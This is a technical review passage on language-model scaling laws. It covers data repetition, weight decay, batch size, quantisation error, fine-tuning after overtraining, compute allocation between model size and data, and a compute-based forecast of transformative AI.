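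The law's practical advice follows from the steep penalty. Once a budget is large enough for many passes, it recommends spending further compute on a larger model and making fewer passes. To test this, the team trained the model that each law recommended for the same data and compute. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the recommendations and results were:

| Law | Parameters | Passes | Loss |
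| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | 700 million | 10 | 3.017 |
| Effective data and model size | 950 million | 7 | 2.962 |
| Repetition penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.875 |

The paper reports perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. The penalty law also gave the best result in two smaller comparisons, though in one it was only 0.009 nats better than the next best.

This seems to contradict Bryant and Liu, whose best model size stops growing when unique data is fixed, partly because the two laws predict different losses. Bryant and Liu use the lowest loss during training, so extra passes never hurt in their formula, while Lovelace and colleagues use the loss at the end, with no early stopping. The advice from Lovelace and colleagues also assumes that a developer has to use the whole budget. If the developer can stop short, their formula has a best model size too. For 200 million tokens,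 its lowest loss at any budget is about 3.205, with roughly 300 million parameters and seven passes. An infinitely large model would only get down to 3.244, because training it for more than one pass would add a very large penalty to the loss.

Their runs support this. With 250 million unique tokens and 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, the recommended model had 700 million parameters and was trained for five passes over the data, reaching a loss of 3.132. With twice the compute, the recommended model had 3 billion parameters and was trained for two passes, reaching a loss of 3.141. The increase of 0.009 is small, but it is well above the difference between two separate training runs of the smaller model, which was less than 0.001. All these runs used the usual weight decay of 0.1.

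### Whether larger models must do worse on fixed data

Both laws therefore imply that a model can be too large for its data, even with unlimited compute. Under Kaplan's coupled law, increasing N never raises the loss, which falls towards a floor set by the dataset. This matches the team's assumption that dropout and early stopping would limit overfitting.

Kim and colleagues trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. They chose the best learning rate and number of passes over the data for each size. Even with this tuning, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter model when weight decay was 0.1.

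They then tuned the weight decay as well. The best values were 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual setting. Now the loss fell at every step up in size, following

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. The best loss under the standard recipe had been about 3.75, so regularisation made far more difference than model size. The gains from size also run out quickly. The curve leaves only about 0.035 nats between a model with 1.4 billion parameters and an infinitely large one, and the estimated floor moved by up to 0.02 between random seeds. "Larger is never worse" fits these results, but beyond a billion parameters larger is hardly better either.

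Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with half as much text. When they tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of passes for each model, the loss fell steadily from 3.616 at 72 million parameters to 3.340 at 1.4 billion. After a single pass over the same text, the loss instead rose with model size, from 4.87 to 5.30. A single pass repeats nothing, so repetition can't have caused this rise. A more likely cause is that one pass took only about 380 update steps, too few to train the larger models properly. The single-pass runs of Lovelace and colleagues took about 1,500 steps on the same amount of text and closely followed an additive law in which larger models do better.

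The strength of the repetition penalty also depends on weight decay. Lovelace and colleagues repeated their grid with four settings, keeping the learning rate and everything else fixed, and fitted the one-constant penalty to each:

| Weight decay | Penalty constant P | Irreducible loss E |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

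P falls by a factor of 29 across the table, while switching to a more heavily filtered collection of training text changed P by only 5%. Strong weight decay makes single-pass training worse, as the rising E reflects, and helps only when text is scarce and compute is plentiful. In the example with 250 million unique tokens, doubling the compute slightly raised the loss at a weight decay of 0.1 but lowered it from 3.075 to 3.013 at a weight decay of 1.0.

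These results explain why training every model with the same recipe can produce what looks like a law of overfitting. In the grid of Xu and colleagues, the best weight decay was 0.1 for the smallest model with 400 million tokens and 3.2 for the largest with 100 million. Using 0.1 throughout therefore suits small models with plenty of text but is far too weak for large models with little text. The resulting damage grows with N and shrinks with U, as N^γ/U^δ does. Bryant and Liu trained their transformers with a weight decay of 0.1 and their MNIST networks with none, though they say their constants hold only for a given training recipe, including its regularisation.

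Whether a larger model overfits therefore depends on the training recipe, at least up to 1.4 billion parameters, the largest size in these experiments. N and U determine how much regularisation a run needs, but a larger model doesn't have to do worse. N* is best read as the size beyond which larger models do worse under a particular recipe. For 200 million tokens, the constants from Muennighoff's runs give an N* of about 220 million parameters. Under the standard recipe of Kim and colleagues, 600 million was the best of the four sizes, and with tuned weight decay they found no such limit. The 220 million and 600 million figures aren't strictly comparable because the runs used different text, but Kim and colleagues' comparison of the two recipes was controlled.

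### The interaction without overfitting

Removing overfitting does not rescue the additive law. Xu and colleagues fitted several laws to their 20 tuned runs, which cover five model sizes and four amounts of unique text. Their own proposal, SoftQ, is

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

This formula also has Meta's outer exponent, but it replaces D with U and ties the exponents together, so it has five constants, the same number as the additive law. It comes from a theory in which a model learns separate skills, from the most common to the rarest, and either its size or its data limits how many it can learn. The formula omits D because the team chose the best number of passes for each run.

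The fitted outer exponent is 0.18, much further from the additive value of 1 than the 0.41 found for single-pass text. With these constants, increasing the number of unique tokens from 100 million to 400 million lowers the loss by 0.26 nats for the 72-million-parameter model and by 0.44 nats for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The additive law's root-mean-square error on the 20 runs was 0.027 nats, against 0.008 for SoftQ. When the team fitted the laws to the three smaller amounts of text and predicted the loss for the largest, the error was 0.031 for the additive law and 0.006 for SoftQ. On the 16 regularised runs of Kim and colleagues, the errors were 0.040 and 0.008 respectively.

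Even the loss that a very large model approaches on fixed data depends on the method. Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of separately trained 300-million-parameter models, and three together beat the loss of 3.43 that their curve gives for a single model of infinite size. They then trained one 300-million-parameter model on the original text mixed with text generated by a group of eight models. It reached 3.36 with no new human-written text. Xu and colleagues lowered the loss by also training each model on copies of the text with random tokens hidden. The reduction was about 0.006 nats at 72 million parameters and 0.03 at 1.4 billion, so the method changed the size of the interaction as well as the loss.

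## Batch size, numerical precision and fine-tuning

The additive law leaves out other training settings besides weight decay. Batch size and the learning-rate schedule also change the pretraining loss, which the law predicts, so two teams that choose them differently will fit different coefficients. Quantisation (rounding a model's weights to save memory) and fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) usually change the model after pretraining. The law was not meant to cover their effects, and it can predict the pretraining loss perfectly even when the modified model gets worse.

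### Splitting data into batch size and steps

A training run processes its D tokens in K steps of M tokens each, so D = MK. A budget of 100 billion tokens could pay for 100,000 steps of 1 million tokens or 25,000 steps of 4 million, and the additive law predicts the same loss for both. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, gives batch size and steps separate terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + H/K^γ

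(The paper writes C for H.) With D fixed, a larger batch lowers the third term but leaves fewer steps, which raises the fourth. The best batch size is

M* = [βB/(γH)]^(1/(β+γ)) · D^(γ/(β+γ))

The best batch size depends on D but not on N. When every run uses its best batch size, the last two terms both shrink as 1/D^τ, with τ = βγ/(β+γ), and the formula reduces to the additive law.

If a team uses the same batch size for all its runs, the formula becomes

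L = (E + B/M^β) + A/N^α + H·M^γ/D^γ

This is also additive in N and D, but the constant is higher and the data exponent is γ instead of τ. Schaipp's fit to one large set of runs has β = 0.139 and γ = 0.182. The data exponent would then be 0.182 with a fixed batch size and 0.079 with the best one. A fitted irreducible loss and data exponent therefore partly reflect how the team chose its batch sizes. Schaipp points out that the Chinchilla paper mentions only "well-tested heuristics" for this choice, so nobody outside DeepMind can correct for it. (A batch size that grows with N alone would also put N into the last term and imitate an interaction between N and D.)

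### One law for all model sizes, or one for each

Schaipp also tried fitting a separate law to each model size:

L = E + B/M^β + H/K^γ

All five coefficients can differ between model sizes, which allows for an interaction between N and D. But these separate laws cannot predict the loss of a model size that nobody has trained.

The comparison used two collections of training runs with many batch sizes and learning rates. The first, from the StepFun study that produced the company's formulas for those two settings, has 300 combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps. The second, from OpenEuroLLM, has 212. Both cover models from roughly 50 million to 1 billion parameters. For each model size, Schaipp held out the runs with the most data.

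The single three-term law had a slightly lower error on StepFun's held-out runs, while the separate laws did better on OpenEuroLLM's. Schaipp suggests that OpenEuroLLM's different optimiser settings for larger models may explain the second result. An interaction between N and D is another possible cause, and the published coefficients offer a way to check. For each OpenEuroLLM model size, they give the reduction in loss from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens, with the best batch size at both budgets:

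| Parameters | Reduction in loss, separate laws | Reduction in loss, three-term law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 million | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 130 million | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 300 million | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 600 million | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 1 billion | 0.21 | 0.17 |

(The coefficients are averages over five fits, so these figures are approximate.)

The benefit of more data rises steadily with model size, as it did when Ajroldi and colleagues fitted Meta's law to OpenEuroLLM's runs, but here the rise appears without any formula linking the sizes. The three-term law has to predict the same reduction in loss from a given increase in data for every model size, which probably explains why it did worse on these runs.

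The same calculation on StepFun's runs gives reductions between 0.23 and 0.32 with no steady trend. This is a little surprising, because the company's Farseer grid shows a clear interaction. But the fits for the two smallest models each use only 13 combinations to estimate five coefficients, so noise could easily hide a trend.

The three-term law is most useful for choosing a batch size. Fitted to StepFun's runs, it gives an optimal batch size of M* = 0.67·D^0.566 tokens, and StepFun's own formula is 0.58·D^0.571. Both recommend about 1.1 million tokens per batch for a run of 100 billion tokens. StepFun needed a full sweep of batch sizes at every combination of N and D because its method uses only the best run from each sweep. Fitting the three-term law also uses the runs with poor batch sizes. With only two randomly chosen batch sizes per combination, or 28% of the runs, the three-term law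 still gave an exponent of 0.555, while StepFun's method gave 0.210. With only one batch size per combination, neither method recovered the result from the full set of runs.

Ajroldi and colleagues found that the best batch size in OpenEuroLLM's runs grows slightly with model size, as N^0.145, which contradicts the law on one detail. A model ten times as large therefore needs a batch about 40% larger. Ignoring this growth wastes little compute, since Schaipp estimates that the largest batch size that wastes no more than 5% of compute is about four times the smallest.

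The three-term law is a poor guide to dividing compute between model size and data, and Schaipp warns against using it for this. Fitted to StepFun's runs, it gives an irreducible loss of practically zero, which can't be right for human language. Its coefficients also imply that the best model size grows as C^0.37, while an additive law fitted directly to the runs with the best batch sizes gives C^0.67.

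### The gain from lowering the learning rate

The learning-rate schedule also affects the final loss. OpenEuroLLM's runs kept the rate constant until a final decay, often called annealing. Annealing lowers the loss, but it took up 79% of the project's compute. If it lowered every model's loss by the same amount, a team could skip it, fit a scaling law to the constant-rate losses and adjust only the irreducible loss. A study by von Rütte and colleagues had concluded that annealing only changes the loss by a constant factor and barely affects the best settings.

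Ajroldi and colleagues found instead that, with the other settings held fixed, the gain from annealing was larger for larger models and tended to increase over the course of training. The gain was also larger with a high learning rate or a small batch, both of which add noise to the updates that annealing can then remove. The best learning rate was up to four times as high for annealed models as for models at the end of the constant phase.

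A law fitted to constant-rate losses would therefore underestimate how much the final loss improves with size and data. This doesn't prove that N and D interact, because the gain from annealing could be the sum of a term in N and a term in D. Some of the effect of model size may also come from comparing models at the same learning rate. The best learning rate falls as models grow, so a rate that suits a small model is relatively high for a large one, and annealing helps more when the rate is high.

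### What rounding the weights adds to the loss

Developers usually train language models with 16-bit numbers. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, so a weight can take only 16 values with 4 bits and 8 with 3 bits. The simplest method divides a group of weights by a scale factor, rounds each result to the nearest whole number, and multiplies by the scale factor again when the model runs. A 4-bit model needs about a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one and often generates text faster, because moving weights from memory to the processor is the main limit on speed.

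Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured how much this rounding raises the loss. They trained models with 30 million to 220 million parameters on 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens, then quantised the finished models. The increase in loss, δ, closely followed

δ = 0.185 · (D^0.507/N^0.344) · e^(−P/0.591)

where P is the number of bits per weight. Removing one bit makes δ 5.4 times as large. Ten times the training data makes it 3.2 times as large, and ten times the parameters cuts it by more than half. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, so the same rounding does more damage.

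The loss of the quantised model is the additive law plus δ. One more token lowers the data term and raises δ, so the quantised loss reaches a minimum where

β · B/D^β = 0.507 · δ

In their fit β is 0.497, almost the same as 0.507, so the minimum comes where the loss added by rounding is about equal to the data term. Training past that point makes the quantised model worse.

The fitted coefficients give these losses for the 30-million-parameter model, rounded to 3 bits:

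| Training tokens | Data term | Loss before rounding | Added by rounding | Loss after rounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 0.502 | 4.101 | 0.138 | 4.239 |
| 6 billion | 0.252 | 3.851 | 0.279 | 4.129 |
| 13 billion | 0.172 | 3.770 | 0.412 | 4.183 |
| 26 billion | 0.122 | 3.720 | 0.586 | 4.306 |

(The constant 0.185 includes an offset whose sign the paper doesn't spell out. With the opposite sign, the quantised loss would not start to rise until about 50 billion tokens, but the team measured a rise within its own range.)

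The quantised model's loss is lowest at about 5.3 billion tokens. Increasing the training data from 6 billion to 26 billion tokens lowers the original model's loss by 0.13 nats but raises the quantised model's loss by 0.18 nats. The losses before quantisation come from an additive law, so the rise in the last column is not evidence against additivity.

The problem depends strongly on the number of bits. For the same model, the minimum moves to about 29 billion tokens at 4 bits and to about 25 trillion at 8 bits, which is more than anyone would use to train such a small model.

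Kumar and colleagues found that the additive law can describe models trained in low precision from the start if N is replaced by a smaller effective number of parameters. This number depends on N and the number of bits but not on D, so the law stays additive. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses the same approach for larger models, with 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters and 8 to 50 billion training tokens.

### Tests of the precision law on larger models

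The largest model in Kumar's quantisation experiments had 220 million parameters, so it was unclear whether δ would keep growing with data in models of practical size. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, quantised hundreds of checkpoints (copies saved during training) from six families of open models, which had up to 32 billion parameters and were trained on up to 15 trillion tokens.

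The clearest case is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. After an early rise, the error from 4-bit rounding stayed roughly flat for the rest of that phase, whereas Kumar's exponent implies that it should have tripled between 1 trillion and 10 trillion tokens. When the learning rate then fell, the error rose sharply, to well above any earlier level. The error in the OLMo 2 models followed a similar pattern, rising slowly while the learning rate fell gradually and quickly when it fell steeply.

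In controlled follow-up experiments, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and annealed copies of it after different amounts of data, up to 100 billion tokens. The rounding error was about the same in all the copies. They then repeated part of Kumar's experiment with two learning-rate schedules. With the original cosine schedule, in which the rate falls throughout the run, the error grew with data as before. With a constant rate followed by a short decay, the error grew more slowly for a 70-million-parameter model and didn't grow for a 160-million-parameter model. The second schedule could also give a lower loss before rounding, so slowing the error's growth did not require a worse model.

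Kumar's team had already tested other rounding methods and another learning-rate schedule and found the same growth with data. But that schedule was a linear decay, which also lowers the learning rate throughout the run, so the test could not separate the effect of data from that of the learning rate.

The learning rate therefore seems to account for most of the growth in error in Kumar's experiments. The amount of data may also contribute, since the error in the 70-million-parameter model grew under both schedules. The law is best read as describing models trained with a particular schedule, and its estimate of when further training becomes harmful shouldn't be applied to models trained differently.

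Higher peak learning rates also reduced the rounding error, sometimes without increasing the loss before rounding. At full precision, averaging the weights of several checkpoints from the constant-learning-rate phase gave a slightly worse model than annealing, but after rounding to 3 bits it gave a better one. Annealing lowers the pretraining loss but makes the weights more sensitive to rounding, so the schedule with the lowest pretraining loss may not produce the best quantised model.

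### Fine-tuning after very long training

Fine-tuning also changes a finished model's weights, which can erase abilities the model already had. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found cases where this damage outweighed the benefit of longer pretraining, a problem they call "catastrophic overtraining".

Their main example is OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. They compared checkpoints from a single training run of 3 trillion tokens, fine-tuning each to follow instructions with a dataset called Anthropic-HH. They tuned the learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged over three fine-tuning runs. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving on every test as pretraining continued. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one from 2.3 trillion:

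- It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions.
- It scored about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions, with similar drops on tests of reasoning and everyday knowledge.

Overall, the fine-tuned model performed only as well as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The drops are modest, but the extra 700 billion tokens were expected to improve the model.

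The damage depended on the task. When the team trained the same checkpoints to answer questions about images, scores on that task kept rising with more pretraining, but performance on PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, fell.

The team found no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This doesn't contradict the OLMo-1B result, because the larger model had seen only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B. If the decline depends on this ratio, it might not appear in the 7-billion-parameter model until well beyond 10 trillion tokens.

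### Growing sensitivity to changes in the weights

Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to what they call progressive sensitivity, meaning that the same change to the weights does more damage after longer pretraining. To test this, they trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens and added random noise of a fixed size to the finished weights. The more tokens a model had been trained on, the more the noise raised its perplexity. At first, pretraining improved the models faster than this damage grew, so the noisy models improved too. Later the damage grew faster than the models improved, and the noisy models got worse. With more noise, this reversal happened after fewer training tokens.

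Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. A lower learning rate changes the weights less and can delay the decline, but may also prevent the model from learning the new task. Even with the best learning rate for each task, long pretraining eventually made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text after fine-tuning on mathematics, code and two classification tasks. It also worsened performance on the new task itself for two of the classification datasets.

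The paper includes a simple mathematical model of how this could happen. A two-layer linear network learns the components of a task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Let σ_n be the strength of component n and d the number of dimensions, and suppose that someone adds noise with variance v to every weight after training. Learning component n then changes the expected loss of the noisy network by at least

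(2dv − σ_n) · σ_n

This is positive once σ_n is less than 2dv. Learning a weak component lowers the original network's loss only slightly, but it adds another component through which the noise can raise the loss. A real transformer is far more complicated, so the result shows only that such a decline is possible without overfitting.

### Data or learning rate?

The OLMo-1B comparison has the same weakness as the early quantisation experiments. Its learning rate fell throughout pretraining, so the later checkpoint had both more data and a lower learning rate. Springer and colleagues acknowledged this and trained their small models separately, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. Sensitivity still grew with data, and differences in the final learning rate cannot explain that growth. But a longer run with this schedule also takes more steps at low learning rates, so the experiment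 did not completely separate the effect of data from that of the learning rate.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that learning rate decay matters more than the number of tokens. They focus on sharpness, or how steeply the loss curves upward around a model's weights. Since they couldn't measure it directly in large models, they added random noise to the weights and recorded how much the predictions changed. This is close to Springer's test, so the two groups agree that sensitive weights cause the damage and differ mainly on what makes them sensitive.

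The clearest evidence again comes from SmolLM3, whose sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and jumped when the rate fell. Forgetting, the loss of existing abilities after fine-tuning, jumped at the same point. In four other models with about 1 billion parameters each, a higher fine-tuning learning rate also caused more forgetting, even among models that had learned the fine-tuning data equally well. Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest fine-tuning rate that still works well on the new task, along with a higher learning rate or a shorter decay in pretraining.

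They confirm that fine-tuning can do more damage to models taken from later in pretraining, but dispute the explanation. Their evidence is mostly correlational, as they concede, and most of their models have between 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. A stronger test would copy the quantisation experiment of Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues by training one model at a constant learning rate, annealing copies after different amounts of data, and fine-tuning each copy in the same way. If the later copies lost no more of their abilities than the earlier ones, the learning rate would be the main cause. If they lost more, the amount of data would matter as well.

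## What the choice of law changes in allocation and forecasts

Meta's law and the additive law use the same formula to divide compute between model size and data, but their fitted coefficients differ, so the splits they give can differ. The choice of law matters much more for predicting loss far beyond the fitted runs.

### One formula for the best split, several answers

Meta's law is L = E + u^k, where u is the sum of the size and data terms. Since the outer exponent doesn't move the minimum, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same function of the coefficients under both laws:

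D/N = (βB/αA)^(2/(α+β)) · (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

If α is larger than β, the ratio rises with compute, and if it is smaller, the ratio falls. The table applies the formula to the fits on three grids:

| Runs and law | Ratio grows as | Tokens per parameter at 10²¹ operations | At 2 × 10²⁵ operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farseer, additive law | C^0.03 | 270 | 380 |
| Farseer, Meta's law | C^−0.11 | 90 | 20 to 40 |
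| SK-Grid, additive law | C^0.05 | 19 | 30 |
| SK-Grid, Meta's law | C^0.07 | 38 | 79 |
| OpenEuroLLM, Meta's law | C^0.17 | 24 | 125 |

(Videau and colleagues give the Farseer exponents and the Farseer ratios at 2 × 10²⁵. The other figures come from rounded coefficients and are approximate.)

On the Farseer runs, Meta's law gives a much smaller data allocation than the additive law, but on SK-Grid it gives a larger one. The interaction itself therefore doesn't favour larger models or more data. Videau and colleagues likewise conclude that the trend depends on the data and architecture.

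The last column is also a very long extrapolation. The Meta paper describes 2 × 10²⁵ operations as one order of magnitude beyond the data, but the most expensive run in the Farseer grid used 4.1 × 10²¹, which is almost 5,000 times less. (The paper also mentions a 100-fold discrepancy between the two laws at frontier scale, but its own figures of 380 and 20 to 40 differ by a factor of 10 to 19.) Over such a distance, small errors in the exponents can greatly change the answer. In the additive fit to the Farseer grid in *Neural Scaling Universality*, the best ratio falls as C^−0.08, while in Meta's fit of the same formula it rises.

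### Why the Farseer grid seems to support opposite trends

Videau and colleagues checked the trend without a scaling law. At the best split, adding 1% more parameters lowers the loss as much as adding 1% more data, so they estimated both slopes across the grid and looked for the points where they match. They did this with the local patches described earlier and with a Gaussian process, which fits one smooth surface to all the runs. The best ratio fell as C^−0.15 with the patches and C^−0.14 with the Gaussian process. Both estimates use the same runs, so a flaw in the runs would affect both, although Videau and colleagues call them fully independent.

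Li and colleagues at StepFun conclude that the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises steadily with compute. They find that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter works between about 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations but gives too little data above that. For the same budgets, Meta's law gives roughly 90 to 110 tokens per parameter. The two teams therefore disagree by a factor of about five inside the grid, before any extrapolation.

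StepFun's and Meta's formulas give opposite rankings for two of the training runs. Both runs used about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, one on a 2.7-billion-parameter model with 80 tokens per parameter and the other on a 6.4-billion-parameter model with 14. StepFun's printed formula predicts a loss about 1.6% lower for the larger model, while Meta's predicts one about 1.9% higher. Rounded constants could explain part of this gap, but each formula is supposed to match its own data to within about half a percent. The most likely explanation is that the teams fitted different measures of loss, as the gap between their fitted loss levels already suggested. The best split between model size and data would then depend on which text a developer uses to measure the loss.

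StepFun's evidence for a rising ratio at large budgets is also thin. Its 6.4-billion-parameter models were trained on at most 14 tokens per parameter, so the benefit of training large models for longer is an extrapolation. The formula is also a poor guide to the ratio at these budgets. Because its predicted loss falls almost to zero for extremely large models, it has no overall best split, only a local minimum in the loss at moderate sizes. With the printed constants, this minimum is at about 12 tokens per parameter for 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, and it disappears by 10²³. The unrounded constants may behave better, but a prediction that depends on the missing digits isn't much use for planning a large run.

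Li and colleagues also note that a rising ratio matches how developers trained recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. This is weak support, because developers often overtrain on purpose.

### What a wrong split costs

Conflicting advice would matter little if the loss barely changed near the optimum. Suppose that a developer trains a model f times smaller than the best one and spends the whole budget, so that it sees f times as many tokens. At the optimum, the size term makes up β/(α+β) of u and the data term makes up the rest, so u rises by the factor

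(β·f^α + α·f^−β)/(α+β)

With the best split, u shrinks as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). Together, these two results show how much less compute would have reached the same loss. For the unrounded 2022 coefficients and Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations, they give:

| Model size | Increase in loss | Compute wasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times too small | 0.005 nats | 14% |
| 4 times too small | 0.022 nats | 45% |
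| 10 times too small | 0.063 nats | 80% |

The penalty is almost as large for models that are too big by the same factors. Epoch AI's refit gives similar figures, with a model four times too small raising the loss by 0.020 nats and wasting 48% of the compute.

An increase of 0.022 nats is only about 1% of the total loss, but reaching the better loss with the wrong split would take nearly twice the compute. That is a large waste for a developer whose main expense is training, but it may be worthwhile for one who expects heavy use, since the model costs a quarter as much to run. An error of a factor of two matters little in either case.

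The share of compute wasted doesn't depend on E or k, because two runs with the same u have the same loss under either law. We can therefore express the disagreement over the Farseer runs as wasted compute. At 2 × 10²⁵ operations, ratios of 380 and 34 tokens per parameter imply model sizes that differ by a factor of 3.3. If Meta's coefficients are right, following the additive law wastes about 39% of the compute. If the additive coefficients are right, following Meta's law wastes about 30%.

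### Small models for heavy use

The compute-optimal split counts only training. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the cost of inference, which means running the finished model. Processing one token takes about 2N operations, so a model that handles I tokens over its lifetime uses a total of

6ND + 2NI

The developer chooses a target loss and looks for the N and D that reach it with the lowest total. Setting the slopes in proportion to the costs gives a modified balance condition:

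αA/N^α = (1 + I/(3D)) · βB/D^β

Without inference, this is the Chinchilla condition. When I is three times D, adding 1% to the model takes twice as much compute as adding 1% to the data, so at the optimum it must also reduce loss by twice as much. The extra factor means the problem has no closed-form solution, so Sardana and colleagues solved it numerically with the 2022 coefficients.

The compute savings grow with inference demand. For a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens, the calculated optimum is 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times as much training data, which cuts total compute by 28%. For the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model and only 100 billion tokens of use, the optimum is 6 billion parameters and 1.18 times the data.

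Counting operations underestimates the cost of inference, because memory limits how fast a model generates text. Sardana and colleagues assumed that generation uses 1% of a processor's capacity, compared with 50% for training. With 2 trillion tokens of inference demand, a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model needs only 1.3% more operations than the best alternative but costs 36% more. All these results assume that the developer can predict demand before training, and that a smaller model of equal quality attracts no more use than a larger one.

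Developers of open models already go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter:

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 143 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| OLMo-1B | 3 trillion | 3,000 |
| SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) | over 10 trillion | over 3,300 |

This advice relies on the law's predictions for small models trained on a lot of data, where the additive law predicts too low a loss and so overstates the benefit of extra tokens. Sardana and colleagues found this in experiments on 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling even at 10,000, a ratio they reached with their smallest model, but more slowly than a law fitted to ordinary runs predicts. For that model, the law fitted to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter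 implies a drop of roughly 0.56 nats between 100 and 10,000 tokens per parameter, while the law fitted to all the runs implies about 0.34. None of the fits described the smallest model's long runs well, and the team concluded that the formula is not flexible enough to cover small and large models together. A missing interaction between model size and data would cause this kind of failure, although 47 runs can't rule out other causes.

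The fitted exponents show how much this could change the advice. The table gives how much data a model half the compute-optimal size needs to match the compute-optimal model's loss. The last column gives the size below which no amount of data is enough, because the size term alone exceeds the target.

| Runs and law | Data needed at half the size | Smallest size that can match |
| --- | --- | --- |
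| Chinchilla, additive law (published) | 2.4 times | 10% |
| Farseer, additive law | 2.3 times | 6% |
| Farseer, Meta's law | 2.5 times | 15% |
| SK-Grid, additive law | 2.4 times | 11% |
| SK-Grid, Meta's law | 3.8 times | 35% |
| OpenEuroLLM, Meta's law | 2.7 times | 17% |

On both grids with two fits, Meta's law makes overtraining more expensive. The difference is slight on Farseer and large on SK-Grid, where halving the model requires 90% more training compute instead of about 20% more. Heavy use can still justify a smaller model, but the demand needed to pay for it is higher. (The steady improvement that Sardana and colleagues observed doesn't contradict these limits, since a model can improve forever without passing its own floor.)

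### A floor that moves with the formula

Errors in E don't affect the best split, but they matter in long-range forecasts, because the other two terms shrink and E becomes most of the prediction. Videau and colleagues found that E falls whenever they let k vary:

| Runs | E under the additive law | E under Meta's law | k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farseer | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| SK-Grid | 1.75 | 1.14 | 0.31 |
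| StepFun's code runs | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Recovered Chinchilla runs | 1.91 | 1.85 | 0.77 |

The floor E and the exponent k both control how the loss curve flattens. The additive law can match a flattening curve only by raising the floor. When k is below 1, the reducible loss falls more slowly at large scale, so a curve with a lower floor looks much the same over the measured range. None of Meta's runs came close to a floor, and the team doesn't interpret the fitted floor of 0.03 as evidence that text is almost perfectly predictable.

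The usual error bars don't account for the choice of law. On Farseer, refitting to different subsets of the runs gave E a standard deviation of 0.01 under the additive law and 0.02 under Meta's law, while switching between the laws changed E by 0.42. Even under the additive law alone, E can depend heavily on the choice of runs. Sardana and colleagues got an E of 0.17 when they fitted only runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, and 1.45 when they fitted all 47 runs.

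On SK-Grid, the two laws make very different predictions at large scale. For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens, the additive coefficients give a loss of about 1.88 nats and Meta's give about 1.57. Meta's figure is below the additive law's floor of 1.75, so one large run could decide between these two fits. With Meta's coefficients, a compute-optimal run on the same mixture of text would reach 1.75 at about 6 × 10²³ operations, roughly the compute used to train Chinchilla.

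### A forecast that depends on the distance to the floor

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) used the additive law to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Their method, the Direct Approach, estimates how much training compute would produce a model whose writing an expert can't reliably tell from a human's over the length of a scientific paper. They assume such a model would be at least as competent as the people it imitates. Because a model could be competent without imitating people this well, they treat this estimate as an upper bound.

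The first step uses the fact that cross-entropy loss is the entropy of the text plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Barnett and Besiroglu take E to be the entropy, so the reducible loss A/N^α + B/D^β is the KL divergence.

Next they ask how much text a judge needs. An ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities gains evidence at an average rate equal to the KL divergence. Starting from even odds, the judge reaches 90% confidence after about

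1.76 / KL

tokens. The 2022 law gives Chinchilla a reducible loss of 0.228 nats, so an ideal judge would need about eight tokens. People are much worse at this, so the method multiplies the result by a "slowdown factor". Epoch AI's median guess for this factor was 53, which raises Chinchilla's figure to about 400 tokens.

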